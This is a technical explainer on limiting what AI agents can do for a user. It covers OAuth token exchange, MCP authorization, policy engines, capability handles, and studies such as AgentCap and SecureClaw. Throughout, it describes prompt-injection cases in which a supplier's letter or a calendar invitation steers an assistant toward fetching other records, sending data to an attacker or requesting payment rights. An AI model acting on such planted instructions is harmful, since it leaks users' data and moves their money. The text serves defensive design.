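permitted calls = requester's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

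The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a call must fall within all three sets. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of invoice 1041. The service account can read 10,000 invoices. Ana's rights reduce that to 120, and the task reduces it to one.

A request for invoice 2077 fails because Ana has no right to read it. If a supplier's letter tells the assistant to also fetch invoice 1042, which is one of the 120 Ana can read, that call fails because the task covers only 1041. The assistant's own rights matter when Ana can do more than the company wants an assistant to do. For example, she might have the right to approve invoices for payment, while the assistant is only allowed to read them. Siu and colleagues recommended that an agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own, which would let the assistant approve the payment. Limiting each call to the intersection of Ana's rights, the task's scope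 and the assistant's own rights would prevent this.

*Bounded Agents* gives a more detailed version of the rule. It defines a scope as four sets: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine like this:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three sets can only shrink when scopes combine, and the set of forbidden combinations can only grow. If the company forbids the assistant to read an invoice and then send outside mail in the same session, Ana's scope cannot remove the ban. Because resources and actions are in separate sets, a scope meant to allow reading invoices and deleting drafts also allows deleting invoices. The paper therefore includes an optional map that lists the permitted resources for each type of action.

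The task's scope is the hardest of the three sets to obtain. The company already has records of Ana's rights and the agent's rights, but for the task it has only the sentence she typed. Surapani and colleagues point out that if a model turns that sentence into a scope, the model writes the policy meant to govern it, and a manipulated prompt could widen that policy. In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts the session declares the task at the outset, and the declared scope may not exceed the rights that already apply. Ana's company could do this with a "Summarise" button on the page for invoice 1041. But if she asks which of her suppliers raised their prices, the task covers all 120 invoices, so the third limit removes none.

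### Exchanging Ana's token

The backend needs proof that a call is for Ana, and the model can't supply it. If `get_invoice` had a `user` argument, the model could fill in the head of finance's name as easily as Ana's. The proof has to come from Ana's login and be sent separately from the text the model writes.

Many web services use OAuth for this, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to somebody's account. An authorization server issues an *access token*, the program attaches the token to its requests, and the service that receives them checks it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), describe how a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular backend. For Ana, the exchange could go as follows:

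1. Ana logs in, and the runtime receives a token that identifies her.
2. Before calling the invoice API, the runtime sends Ana's token to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which represents the person the request is for. It sends its own token as the *actor token*, which represents the party that will act. It also names the invoice API as the target and asks for the scope `invoices.read`.
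3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may read invoices for Ana.
4. If it may, the server issues a new token for the invoice API.
5. The runtime attaches this token to the model's call for invoice 2077.
6. The API checks the token, looks up Ana's rights and refuses.

The new token could contain these fields, along with an expiry time:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
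  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" },
  "aud": "invoice-api",
  "scope": "invoices.read"
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, `act` is the actor, and `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. The model supplies the number 2077 but never handles these tokens, so a prompt injection can change the number but not the name in the tokens.

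Jones and colleagues call this kind of arrangement *delegation*, because the assistant keeps its own identity while it acts for Ana. The alternative is *impersonation*, where the token identifies only Ana, so the API can't distinguish her from the assistant or apply a separate rule to the assistant's calls. The authorization server can still apply the assistant's limits when it chooses the token's scope. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

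A token for the head of finance would carry the same `invoices.read` scope, so the API still has to check access to the individual invoice. Surapani and colleagues mention another published standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which adds structured details about a particular transaction. A token could use it to limit access to invoice 1041. The client and the API would have to agree on what these details mean, and no standard defines how to translate Ana's sentence into them.

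Requesting one token for several services can also give the assistant more rights than anyone intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a token's rights are effectively every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose the runtime needs to read invoices and delete old calendar entries. If it requests one token with the scopes `read` and `delete` for both services, it also gets the right to delete invoices. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

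If an administrator cancels Ana's original token, the exchanged token may still work until it expires, unless the company has built a way to cancel both. This could matter if the exchanged token lasts a day rather than a minute.

### Tokens for one service only

If the assistant also uses an outside translation service and the runtime sends that service a general token of Ana's, the service's operator could present the token to the invoice API and read her 120 invoices.

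*Audience binding* closes this route. When the client requests a token, it names the service that will receive the token in the `resource` parameter defined by RFC 8707. The authorization server records that service in the token, and every service rejects tokens meant for another. According to the security guidance in Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection works only if the authorization server supports it.

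The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires clients to send the `resource` parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it. MCP servers must check that each token was issued for them, and they "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". This rules out *token passthrough*, in which a server accepts a token meant for a different service, or forwards the token it received to the system behind it.

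If Ana's company puts an MCP server in front of its invoice API, the runtime therefore needs a token for the MCP server, and the MCP server needs a separate credential for the API. Token exchange can supply that credential and keep Ana's name in it, but MCP's authorization text doesn't list token exchange among the standards it builds on. A developer could obey the ban on passthrough and still connect to the API with the old service account, and Ana would get invoice 2077. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that MCP's rules govern the step from client to server, not the steps after it.

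Authorization also remains optional in MCP, as it was in the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that run as a local process and exchange text directly with the program that started them should not use the OAuth procedure. They take their credentials from their environment instead, often from a token in a configuration file.

When a token's scopes don't cover a call, the MCP server can reply with the scopes the call requires, and the client can ask for a token that includes them. This *step-up authorization* lets the assistant start with `invoices.read` and request the right to make payments only when a task calls for it. The server may work out the required scopes from the call's arguments.

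But the model's call triggers the request, so an instruction in a supplier's letter could lead to a screen asking Ana to grant payment rights. She would have to notice that she never asked for a payment. The specification also has clients request their earlier scopes along with the new ones, to keep permissions they still need. The assistant's token can therefore gain permissions over a long session, whereas under the intersection rule each new limit can only reduce what the assistant may do.

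### Asking whether Ana may read invoice 2077

A call with a valid token can still be refused. In explaining MCP's roles, the Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The authorization server establishes who the requester is and what they were granted, and the MCP server decides whether the token is valid for that server and whether local policy allows the call.

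The tool's own code can make that decision, or it can ask a *policy engine*, a separate program that answers authorization questions from rules and records. For Ana's request, the question would have these parts:

| Part of the question | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Ana | The token |
| Agent | Invoice assistant | The token |
| Action | Read | The tool's code |
| Resource | Invoice 2077 | The model's argument |
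| Task | Summarise invoice 1041 | The session, which the model can't edit |

The engine finds that Ana has no right to invoice 2077 and returns a denial, so the tool never queries the database. The tool also has to refuse the call if the engine returns an error or doesn't respond.

As with an allowlist, somebody has to keep the engine's records of Ana's rights current. For a search such as `list_invoices`, checking each of 10,000 invoices in turn would be slow, so the engine should instead supply a condition that limits the query to Ana's 120. If the tool says "forbidden" for 2077 and "not found" for a number that doesn't exist, Ana can find out which invoices exist. Giving the same reply in both cases prevents this.

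Surapani and colleagues compare six places for such a check, from a guard next to the model to the service that holds the data. A check near the model can use the conversation and the earlier steps of the task, but code that calls the tool by another route bypasses it. A check at the service is harder to bypass, but it can often use only the identity of the credential holder. Ana's company could check the task's scope in the runtime and her rights at the invoice API.

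Checking each call can add very little delay. In *Bounded Agents*, 99% of checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle machine. Surapani and colleagues expect a check to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds if the policy considers the whole task and the origin of each argument, which adds up in a session with hundreds of calls.

### Why not use Ana's full token?

A developer could skip the exchange and let the assistant use a token with all of Ana's rights. The invoice API would refuse 2077 just as reliably, but the two approaches differ in what else the token can do and what the logs record.

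| | Service account | Ana's full token | Exchanged token that names both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the invoice API identifies | The service account | Ana | Ana, with the assistant acting for her |
| Result for invoice 2077 | Returns it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Limits on the assistant alone | Apply | Don't apply | Apply |
| What a thief could do with the token | Whatever the service account can do | Whatever Ana can do, at every service that accepts it | Read Ana's invoices for one minute |
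| Log entry after reading 1041 | "Service account read 1041" | "Ana read 1041" | "Assistant read 1041 for Ana" |

Someone investigating a leak needs the last of those log entries. With the service account, the log can't show which employee saw an invoice. With Ana's full token, she appears to have opened invoices that the assistant opened, perhaps following instructions in a letter. Surapani and colleagues found the service-account pattern in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents. Every call there can be traced to the agent's service role, but the identity the platform checks doesn't include the person the agent was working for.

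Refused calls belong in the log too. A refusal for 2077 shows that something went wrong, though not where the number came from.

### MCP servers that don't identify the caller

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often MCP servers fail to connect a call with the party that made it, a fault they call *caller identity confusion* in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. Typically, one user logs in and the server keeps the resulting access. Anyone who can reach the server afterwards can use that access without stealing a password or token.

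The sample was 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, from two existing datasets. The analysis had three stages:

1. The researchers used the code scanner CodeQL to find where each MCP tool starts to run.
2. They followed the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for a check that applied to the current caller.
3. Where the code had a check but its effect was unclear, they ran the server and called the tool. If the call succeeded without an authorization failure, they concluded that the existing login was enough to use it.

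The study classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as vulnerable. Adding up the categories in its breakdown gives 1,279 servers with no authorization check, 242 that check once and store the result, and 1,639 that check while running but rely on shared memory or on incomplete checks. Some servers have more than one of these faults. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is 53% of those, so the 46.4% seems to be calculated by counting the other 700 or so as unaffected.

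One example is a Git server that runs commands for any caller without checking who the caller is, and an attacker can use Git's settings to run other programs through it. Other servers let any caller move the mouse, type, or take screenshots. A Slack server and a server for Amazon's cloud costs each log in once with powerful credentials and use them for every later call.

The percentage describes code, not the share of installations that an outsider could attack. The study assumes an attacker who can send calls to the server, but many MCP servers run on one person's computer and receive calls only from the program that started them, so a missing caller check may do little harm there. In the live tests, the researchers put a proxy in front of both local and networked servers, which made the servers easier to test but hid this difference. The tests also showed that a call worked under an existing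 login, which is weaker evidence than showing that a second person could use the first person's access.

The detection tool also makes mistakes. Its authorization stage found 92.3% of what it should have found in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates between 4% and 5%.

Huang and colleagues also looked at 87 widely used projects, each with over 1,000 stars on GitHub, and found eight (9%) with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely. In the large sample, the study flagged about 65% of the servers with that many stars as vulnerable. The two figures count different things, but the gap suggests that far fewer servers are open to a serious attack than are flagged as vulnerable.

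The researchers don't blame the MCP specification, which leaves the scope of a stored login to developers. They propose a separate session for each connection, tied to the caller's identity. But their sample code compares a client name given at connection time with a stored name, then loads the same stored token into every session. The client name doesn't prove identity, and it identifies a program, not a person. Ana and the head of finance both use the assistant, so both would pass the comparison and get the same token. The server needs a separate token for each user to distinguish between them.

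### When other people read the answer

So far, only Ana has seen the reply. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a case where a whole channel sees it, taken from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, and the agent uses the CFO's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's reply shows everyone in the channel the chief executive's salary.

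Checking the analyst's rights would have stopped this leak, because the agent used the CFO's rights to answer the analyst's question. But if the CFO asks the same question in the channel, the check passes because the CFO has the right to the data, and the analyst still reads the answer.

Kolhe's remedy extends the intersection to everyone in the channel. Before fetching anything, the system works out which data all the members may see and gives the assistant a token for only that data. Suppose Ana and Ben share a channel. Ben may read 90 invoices, and Ana may read 30 of those, so the assistant can use those 30 in its replies. If the head of finance joins, who may also read those 30, the number doesn't change. If an intern with no access to invoices joins, it falls to zero, and the assistant can't discuss any invoice in that channel.

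The intern could also join the channel a day later and read the earlier answers. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the channel's history from new members or have the assistant send sensitive answers to Ana in a private message. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and gives no measurements of how often people would run into such limits.

The four serious product flaws from 2025 that Kolhe presents as cases of the same problem fit it only loosely. Computing what all the members of a channel may see wouldn't have prevented any of these attacks. In Anthropic's Slack server, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, planted text caused data to be sent to an attacker's server, which isn't a member of any channel. In ServiceNow's product, an attacker who knew a user's email address could pose as that user, so the system had the wrong requester.

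### When nobody is logged in

Suppose Ana wants a list of overdue invoices every Monday at 6 a.m. She isn't logged in then, so the runtime has no fresh token to exchange.

It could store a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange typically doesn't issue one, but can when a program has to work without the user present. MCP clients may request this access, called `offline_access`, if the authorization server offers it, but they may not receive it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July revision's text on refresh tokens and step-up authorization as a clearer framework for long-running agents.

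With a refresh token, the job still acts for Ana, and the API can check her current rights each Monday. If she changes departments on a Friday, the next list reflects the change. But the stored token is a worthwhile target for a thief because it works without her being present. An administrator also has to remember to cancel it when she leaves the company.

The job could instead have its own account, with the right to read only overdue invoices. This suits a report that belongs to a department, because the job keeps running after Ana leaves. But the check then no longer includes a requester, so the invoice API can't determine from the caller who may read the report, and the company has to decide.

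Nobody can approve a step-up request at six in the morning either, so a job that needs more rights should stop and leave a message, even though Ana will then have no list when she arrives. Long jobs have a related problem, which Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay. A call that was valid as the first step of a task may no longer be valid as the fiftieth, even if the token hasn't expired, because Ana has changed her instructions or the task is already complete.

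Some agents start when an email arrives. The sender triggered the work, but a supplier shouldn't gain the company's rights by sending an email, and Ana may not have seen the message yet. So the company has to name an owner for the job in advance and limit the job to what that owner may do.

### When one agent calls another

Longer chains of agents were the setting for Surapani and colleagues' invoice case, in which an email's request for money reached a finance agent. Suppose the user there is Ana. The rule would apply at each step as follows:

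1. Ana asks the first agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The task's scope allows reading and nothing else.
2. The first agent reads a message that asks for a payment. Reading it is within the scope.
3. The first agent passes the request to the finance agent, whose own role allows reading and paying.
4. The infrastructure intersects the two scopes. Only reading is in both, so the finance agent may read but not pay.
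5. The finance agent calls the payment tool anyway, and the tool refuses.

In the original case, the payment went through because the read-only restriction stayed behind at the third step.

*Bounded Agents* applies its formula at every hop, so each agent gets the previous agent's scope, further limited by its own role. Software outside the agents calculates this scope. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the set of resources a compromised agent can reach never grows along the chain. Its author tested an implementation on 99 chains, each two to eight hops long.

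Token exchange can record a chain like this by placing one `act` field inside another, so that the token identifies both agents as well as Ana to the payment tool. But recording who passed on the request doesn't limit what the token allows, so it could list both agents correctly and still permit payments.

The record isn't yet reliable across different systems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating the chain from one exchange to the next, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent format for agents that act for people across organisational boundaries. Both documents are drafts.

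If the finance agent belonged to an outside accounting firm, the firm's systems might have no record of who Ana is or what `invoices.read` means at her company. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation of such an arrangement, so they assembled an illustrative one from what the protocols make possible.

### Calls that pass every check

Limiting calls to the task's scope can stop many injected calls that Ana's own rights would allow. *Bounded Agents* measured this by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have followed the injected instructions. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, the success rate for sending data out fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. Binding the session to a declared task reduced the success rate for destroying data from 38.6%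 to 4.0%, and for manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Ordinary usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. One independent researcher ran these tests on his own design, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether an individual authorised action is the right one.

Surapani and colleagues give an example of such a check succeeding. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system blocks both of the resulting calls without anyone having to recognise the invitation's text as an attack. It denies the call to the personnel database because the task covers only the calendar, and it denies the email because the task includes no right to send anything.

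If the check is instead made at the mail service, a gateway there receives a valid token and an external address. Without more information about the task, it has to either refuse all external mail or let this message through. A wrapper around the mail tool can enforce a rule about recipients, but it can't distinguish the injected message from one the user wanted.

Sending mail is often part of the task, too. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to read a supplier's letter and reply with the invoice it concerns. A line in the letter says to send replies to a different address, which belongs to someone other than the supplier. Ana may read invoice 1041 and write to any address. The assistant has both rights as well, and the task requires both. The token correctly identifies Ana, so the policy engine allows the calls and the invoice goes to the address in the letter. A ban on reading an invoice and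 then sending mail would block this message, but it would also block every ordinary reply that includes an invoice.

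## Can a tool accept references that already carry the rights?

The policy engine takes a record ID that the model wrote and looks up whether Ana may use it. In Hardy's remedy for the compiler, the user passes a capability instead of a file name, so that lookup isn't needed. An agent's tools could similarly refuse record IDs and accept only *handles*, opaque references that the model can pass on but can't make up.

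### Two ways to copy a file

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, compare two Unix commands that both copy `foo.txt` to `bar.txt`:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

With `cp`, the shell passes two strings to the program, which opens the files itself. The user might type any pair of names, so `cp` needs the right to open every file the user can open. With `cat`, the shell opens both files first and passes the program two *file descriptors*, which are references to open files. `cat` then needs only the right to read one file and write to the other.

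In practice, Unix runs both `cat` and `cp` with all of the user's rights. `cat` could lose almost all of them and still work, while `cp` needs access to every file that the user might name.

`get_invoice(invoice_id)` works like `cp`. Its argument can be any invoice number, so the service account that runs it must be able to open any invoice a requester might legitimately name. For an assistant that serves the whole company, that means all 10,000 invoices. The account's wide rights therefore result from the tool taking an invoice number as its argument, and not only from careless administration. A fixed permissions file can't solve this, because the rights a program needs change with each request.

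### Ana's invoices as handles

In Ana's company, the runtime can do the job that the shell does for `cat`:

1. Ana asks about her invoices, and the model calls `list_invoices()`.
2. The runtime runs the listing with Ana's token, so the invoice API returns her 120 invoices.
3. The runtime creates the handles h1 to h120 and stores what each one refers to. The model receives the handles, each with a short description such as the supplier and the date.
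4. The model calls `get_invoice(h7)`. The runtime looks up h7, finds invoice 1041 and fetches it.

The stored table could look like this:

| Handle | Record | Session | Operation | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Invoice 388 | Ana's, opened 9:02 | Read | 10:02 |
| h7 | Invoice 1041 | Ana's, opened 9:02 | Read | 10:02 |
| h120 | Invoice 9316 | Ana's, opened 9:02 | Read | 10:02 |

If the model writes `get_invoice(2077)`, the lookup fails because 2077 isn't a handle. `get_invoice(h121)` fails too. The model could guess h8, but that refers to another of Ana's invoices. No string the model can pass to `get_invoice` retrieves invoice 2077.

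A model can write any string, so these handles aren't unforgeable the way object references are in some programming languages. The runtime provides the protection by accepting a string as a handle only if Ana's session has a row for it. Rajani and colleagues' formal model of capabilities similarly checks every reference that a program computes against a policy on who may use it, so it works even for languages in which a program can calculate an arbitrary memory address.

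The web's per-user numbering of records is a simple version of the same thing. With handles, the access check still happens, but at the point when the runtime creates the handle. If Ana types "show me invoice 1041", the model needs a tool such as `find_invoice(number)` that runs under her rights and returns either a handle or "not found". That tool takes a name, so it has to check it properly. But if the company has 30 invoice tools, only the two that list and search need this check, because the 28 that read, summarise, export or forward invoices accept handles.

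With a listing, every handle in the table refers to an invoice that Ana may read, but the model still picks which one to use. To record her choice as well, the runtime can create the handle from something she does outside the conversation. *The Structure of Authority* describes Polaris, an HP Labs prototype that does this for an ordinary copy of Excel running in an account with almost no rights. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet or selects it in a file dialog, Polaris gives Excel the right to edit that one file. It doesn't ask for permission separately, because the user grants it by choosing the file. Similarly, if Ana clicks on invoice 1041 in a list beside the chat, the runtime can create a single handle for it, and the model has no other invoice to confuse it with.

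### Storage, expiry and revocation

The runtime can store the mapping in a table, as above, or put the information in the handle itself as a signed token. Any server with the right key can verify a signed token without contacting the issuer. But the token stays valid until it expires, so cancelling one early requires a list of cancelled tokens in storage that the servers share. A long token is also hard for a model to copy exactly, so the runtime would probably keep the token and show the model a short label.

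The labels should contain nothing that an outsider wrote. If the runtime made them from invoice titles, a supplier could put an instruction into one. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, numbers handles in the order of the operations that produce them, and its rules forbid identifiers that encode, count or depend on the stored contents.

Suppose Ana loses access to invoice 1041 at 9:30, but her handle h7 lasts until 10:02. If the runtime fetches invoices with her token, the invoice API checks her current rights and refuses the request. If it fetches them with the service account, h7 keeps working until 10:02 unless somebody deletes its row first, so the systems that record Ana's rights have to notify the runtime when those rights change.

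*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, recommends using a *proxy* to make access revocable. The owner keeps the real capability and gives out a reference to a small program that forwards requests to it. Switching the program off makes the reference useless at once. Older analyses claimed to prove that capability systems couldn't revoke access. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* attributes that result to the assumption that a system controls access only by changing who holds which rights. With a proxy, the holder keeps the same reference and only the program's behaviour changes.

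A similar program can narrow a capability. Semgrep gives the example of a wrapper that takes read and write access to a file system and offers only read access to one subdirectory. Ana's runtime could turn a handle that permits reading and approving invoice 1041 into one that permits only reading, and pass that to a second agent. An agent that starts with no invoice handles has to receive one from a component that already has it or create a new record, because it can't obtain a handle by guessing. This restriction would suit the separate agent that reads the open web.

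### Handles that hide the contents

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) built a system with working handles, mainly to keep confidential text away from the model. When a tool returns protected data, a trusted gateway stores it and gives the model a reference ID and a short summary. In their example, an agent has to send an invoice to an approver. The model receives the ID INV_42 and a summary with the vendor, amount and due date. It can pass INV_42 to another tool, but it can't use it to read the full invoice.

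For each ID, the gateway records who may use it, in which session and until when, the version of the object, and the outside destinations that may receive it. To send the invoice, the model proposes a call. The gateway adds the authenticated caller and session, then uses a secret key to compute a code from the complete request. A policy engine approves or refuses the request with that exact code. A separate program, the only one that can reach the email service, recomputes the code before it sends anything. If somebody changes the recipient after the approval, the codes won't match and the program doesn't send the invoice.

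Ma and Schmid tested the system mainly with GPT-4o mini. On 629 attacked cases from AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31.48% without a defence to 0.64% with the system, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems, the share of attacked scenarios with any leak fell from 93.95% to 3.23%.

They also compared runs with and without handles in 24 attacked scenarios. Even with the check on outgoing actions still running, secrets appeared in the messages between agents in about a fifth of the scenarios without handles, compared with none when handles were used. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising, since an agent can't repeat text that it never received.

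Hiding the contents limits how the assistant can help Ana. Given only the vendor, amount and due date, it can forward an invoice but can't explain a clause in it. The summary can also include some of the supplier's text, in fields of up to 512 characters, which is enough for an instruction, although the gateway removes some suspicious markers first.

### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use the word "capability" for a signed token that an agent needs for each tool call. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then goes through seven checks, in this order:

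1. The system hasn't *sandboxed* the agent, which here means withdrawn all its rights after suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
3. Each protected argument has an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, from the same session, for everything that this capability depends on.
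7. The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of rights.

If the call passes all seven, the engine issues a token tied to one agent, session, action, resource and intent, with an expiry time and a call budget. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token's signature and checks that it hasn't expired, been revoked or used up its budget, and that its agent, action and resource match the call.

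In the sample banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance. The policy also forbids a recipient that came only from untrusted text, such as a transaction record with a planted instruction. If the same recipient appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If a token has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the new token must satisfy:

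a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Rights can therefore never grow along a chain, and every chain has a maximum length. The gateway checks the whole chain back to the original token before it forwards a call. But since r′ = r, the first agent can't narrow the resource. If it holds a token for all invoices, it can give a second agent a token with fewer calls and less time, but not one for invoice 1041 alone.

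The trust score can interfere with legitimate work. Scores start at 0.8 by default, and every refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. One refusal takes a new agent to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample policy requires for a payment. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. After three refusals in a row, the system sandboxes the agent. A supplier whose letter provokes three such refusals could therefore stop the assistant from working, even without stealing anything.

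### AgentCap's results

The tests used all of AgentDojo (97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases) and the 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also made 51 ordinary cases from InjecAgent's 17 user tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack | Change on ordinary tasks |
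|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The changes on ordinary tasks are only three to seven tasks in size, so the order could easily differ in another run. The drops in attack success are much too large for variation between runs to explain.

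AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy at runtime. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agent completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.04% under Progent. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

The policies are the main reason for caution. For AgentDojo, the researchers wrote one for each domain from descriptions of the tools and user tasks, and froze it before the tests. It contained no rules against particular attack texts, but it did draw on the user tasks, and a real company doesn't have a list of everything its employees will ask for. For InjecAgent, the policy also drew on the benchmark's record of which tool is legitimate for each task, which is much of what the policy was supposed to determine.

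Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o targeted only the reply text, which a check on tool calls can't affect. In others, the attacker's value was in an argument the policy didn't protect, or had come through a field the policy didn't label as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the last two groups policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. That is accurate, but a company that writes its own policy would have gaps too.

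### A capability or a permit?

With handles, the model can choose only among those it already has. In AgentCap, by contrast, the model first proposes a call, and the engine then issues a token if the policy allows it. If the proposed call has no link to the requester, the token can't add one. The token is more like a permit for one call, and it's useful because nobody can save it for later or use it in another session.

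Suppose Ana's company adopts AgentCap with a policy modelled on the banking sample, where the resource is "invoices" and the invoice number is a protected argument. Ana types a request for invoice 2077. The number comes from her own message, which counts as a trusted source, so the check on arguments passes. The token names the agent but not Ana, and the service account can read the invoice, so she gets it. If the number comes from a supplier's letter instead, AgentCap refuses because of the third check, on where the value came from, and not because of the token's signature.

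The token's resource is also much broader than what a call affects. In the banking sample, the resource is `bank_account/transfers`, with no recipient or amount. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, and the trusted software around the agent then has to forward the same recipient. SecureClaw's approval is stricter here because it covers the complete request.

Semgrep's essay proposes something in between for A2A, a protocol through which agents call one another. Before an agent starts a task, it requests a capability with limits, for instance to read files in `/reports/2025-Q1/` for five minutes. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files, the deletion fails because the capability covers only reading. But each call still carries a file path written by the model, next to the capability's ID:

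```
"arguments": {"path": "/reports/2025-Q1/summary.txt"},
"capabilityId": "cap_7f3a9b"
```

The server still has to check that the path lies inside the permitted folder, so `..` and symbolic links cause the same problems as before. Because the agent supplies the capability and the path separately, the design removes ambient authority but doesn't give the system what *Capability Myths Demolished* calls Property A. During the proposed migration, Semgrep would also let a call without a capability use the agent's ambient rights, so an agent under an attacker's influence could use those rights by leaving out the capability ID.

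*ToolFence* (2026) derives its capabilities from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, so a supplier's letter can't influence them. A separate model call sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools, and ordinary code overwrites several fields in its output so that the model can't widen its own authority. The design would still break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no policy may come from a model's output, because a model writes part of the policy, even though it reads no untrusted text. Ana's request may also not contain the value a tool needs. If she asks for a supplier's latest invoice, a tool has to search for the invoice number first.

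### Where handles stop helping

A model with two valid handles can use the wrong one. If Ana has listed her invoices, a supplier's letter can still contain a request for "the largest invoice from last month", and the model can match that description to h31. The supplier doesn't need to know the handle's name. Ma and Schmid found this kind of failure in their own results. Four attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded, and the policy permitted all four. In three of them, the call went to a person the attacker chose or lacked a link to its context, and in the fourth, a permitted action was applied to the wrong object. Giving the model fewer handles reduces the risk, and if it has only the handle for the invoice that Ana clicked on, it can't choose a different invoice.

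Handles are harder to create for new recipients. The runtime can create them for Ana's 400 colleagues from the company directory, and for the sender of each message she receives. Other addresses have no handle yet. If Ana types one into the chat, the runtime could create a handle from her message without using the model. If the address appears only inside a letter, somebody has to decide whether it should get a handle, because a tool that turned any string into a recipient handle would remove the protection. SecureClaw avoids this question in its example, where the invoice is a handle but the recipient is a plain address that the policy engine has to check.

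Almost every existing API takes names. A company can put a translation layer in front of its invoice API that accepts h7 from the model and sends 1041 to the backend. The runtime also has to translate in the other direction, because Ana wouldn't understand an answer such as "h7 is overdue". The translation layer needs the right to open whatever the handles refer to, so it has to be small and correct. *The Structure of Authority* describes the same limit for old desktop programs. Polaris can restrict Excel from outside, but it can't make Excel divide its rights among its own parts, so a macro gets every right Excel has.

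A handle hardly fits into `run_sql`, because a query's text names tables and columns and selects rows by their properties. The closest equivalent is a database connection that already carries Ana's rights, through which the model can write any query those rights allow. Handles are easier to use for work on many records at once. *PerMIT* includes handles for whole collections, so a tool could accept one for "Ana's invoices from this year" and return a total without the model having to copy 120 separate references.

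### Attacks that capabilities can't stop

Even a perfect system of handles can't stop an attack in which the deputy already has the right reference and the attacker influences what goes through it. Rajani and colleagues call this *implicit designation*, as opposed to *explicit designation*, in which the attacker supplies the reference to the target.

Their examples translate fairly directly to Ana's assistant. The table compares capabilities with two kinds of provenance tracking, which label values with the parties that influenced them:

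| Attack in the paper | Similar case for the assistant | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking conditions as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gives the compiler the billing file as its output | A letter supplies the ID of a record that its author can't change | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The deputy copies the attacker's value into a protected place | Text from a letter ends up in a payment record | No guarantee | Stops it | Stops it |
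| The attacker controls a condition that selects the value to write | A letter claims a dispute, which changes the invoice's status | No guarantee | No guarantee | Stops it |
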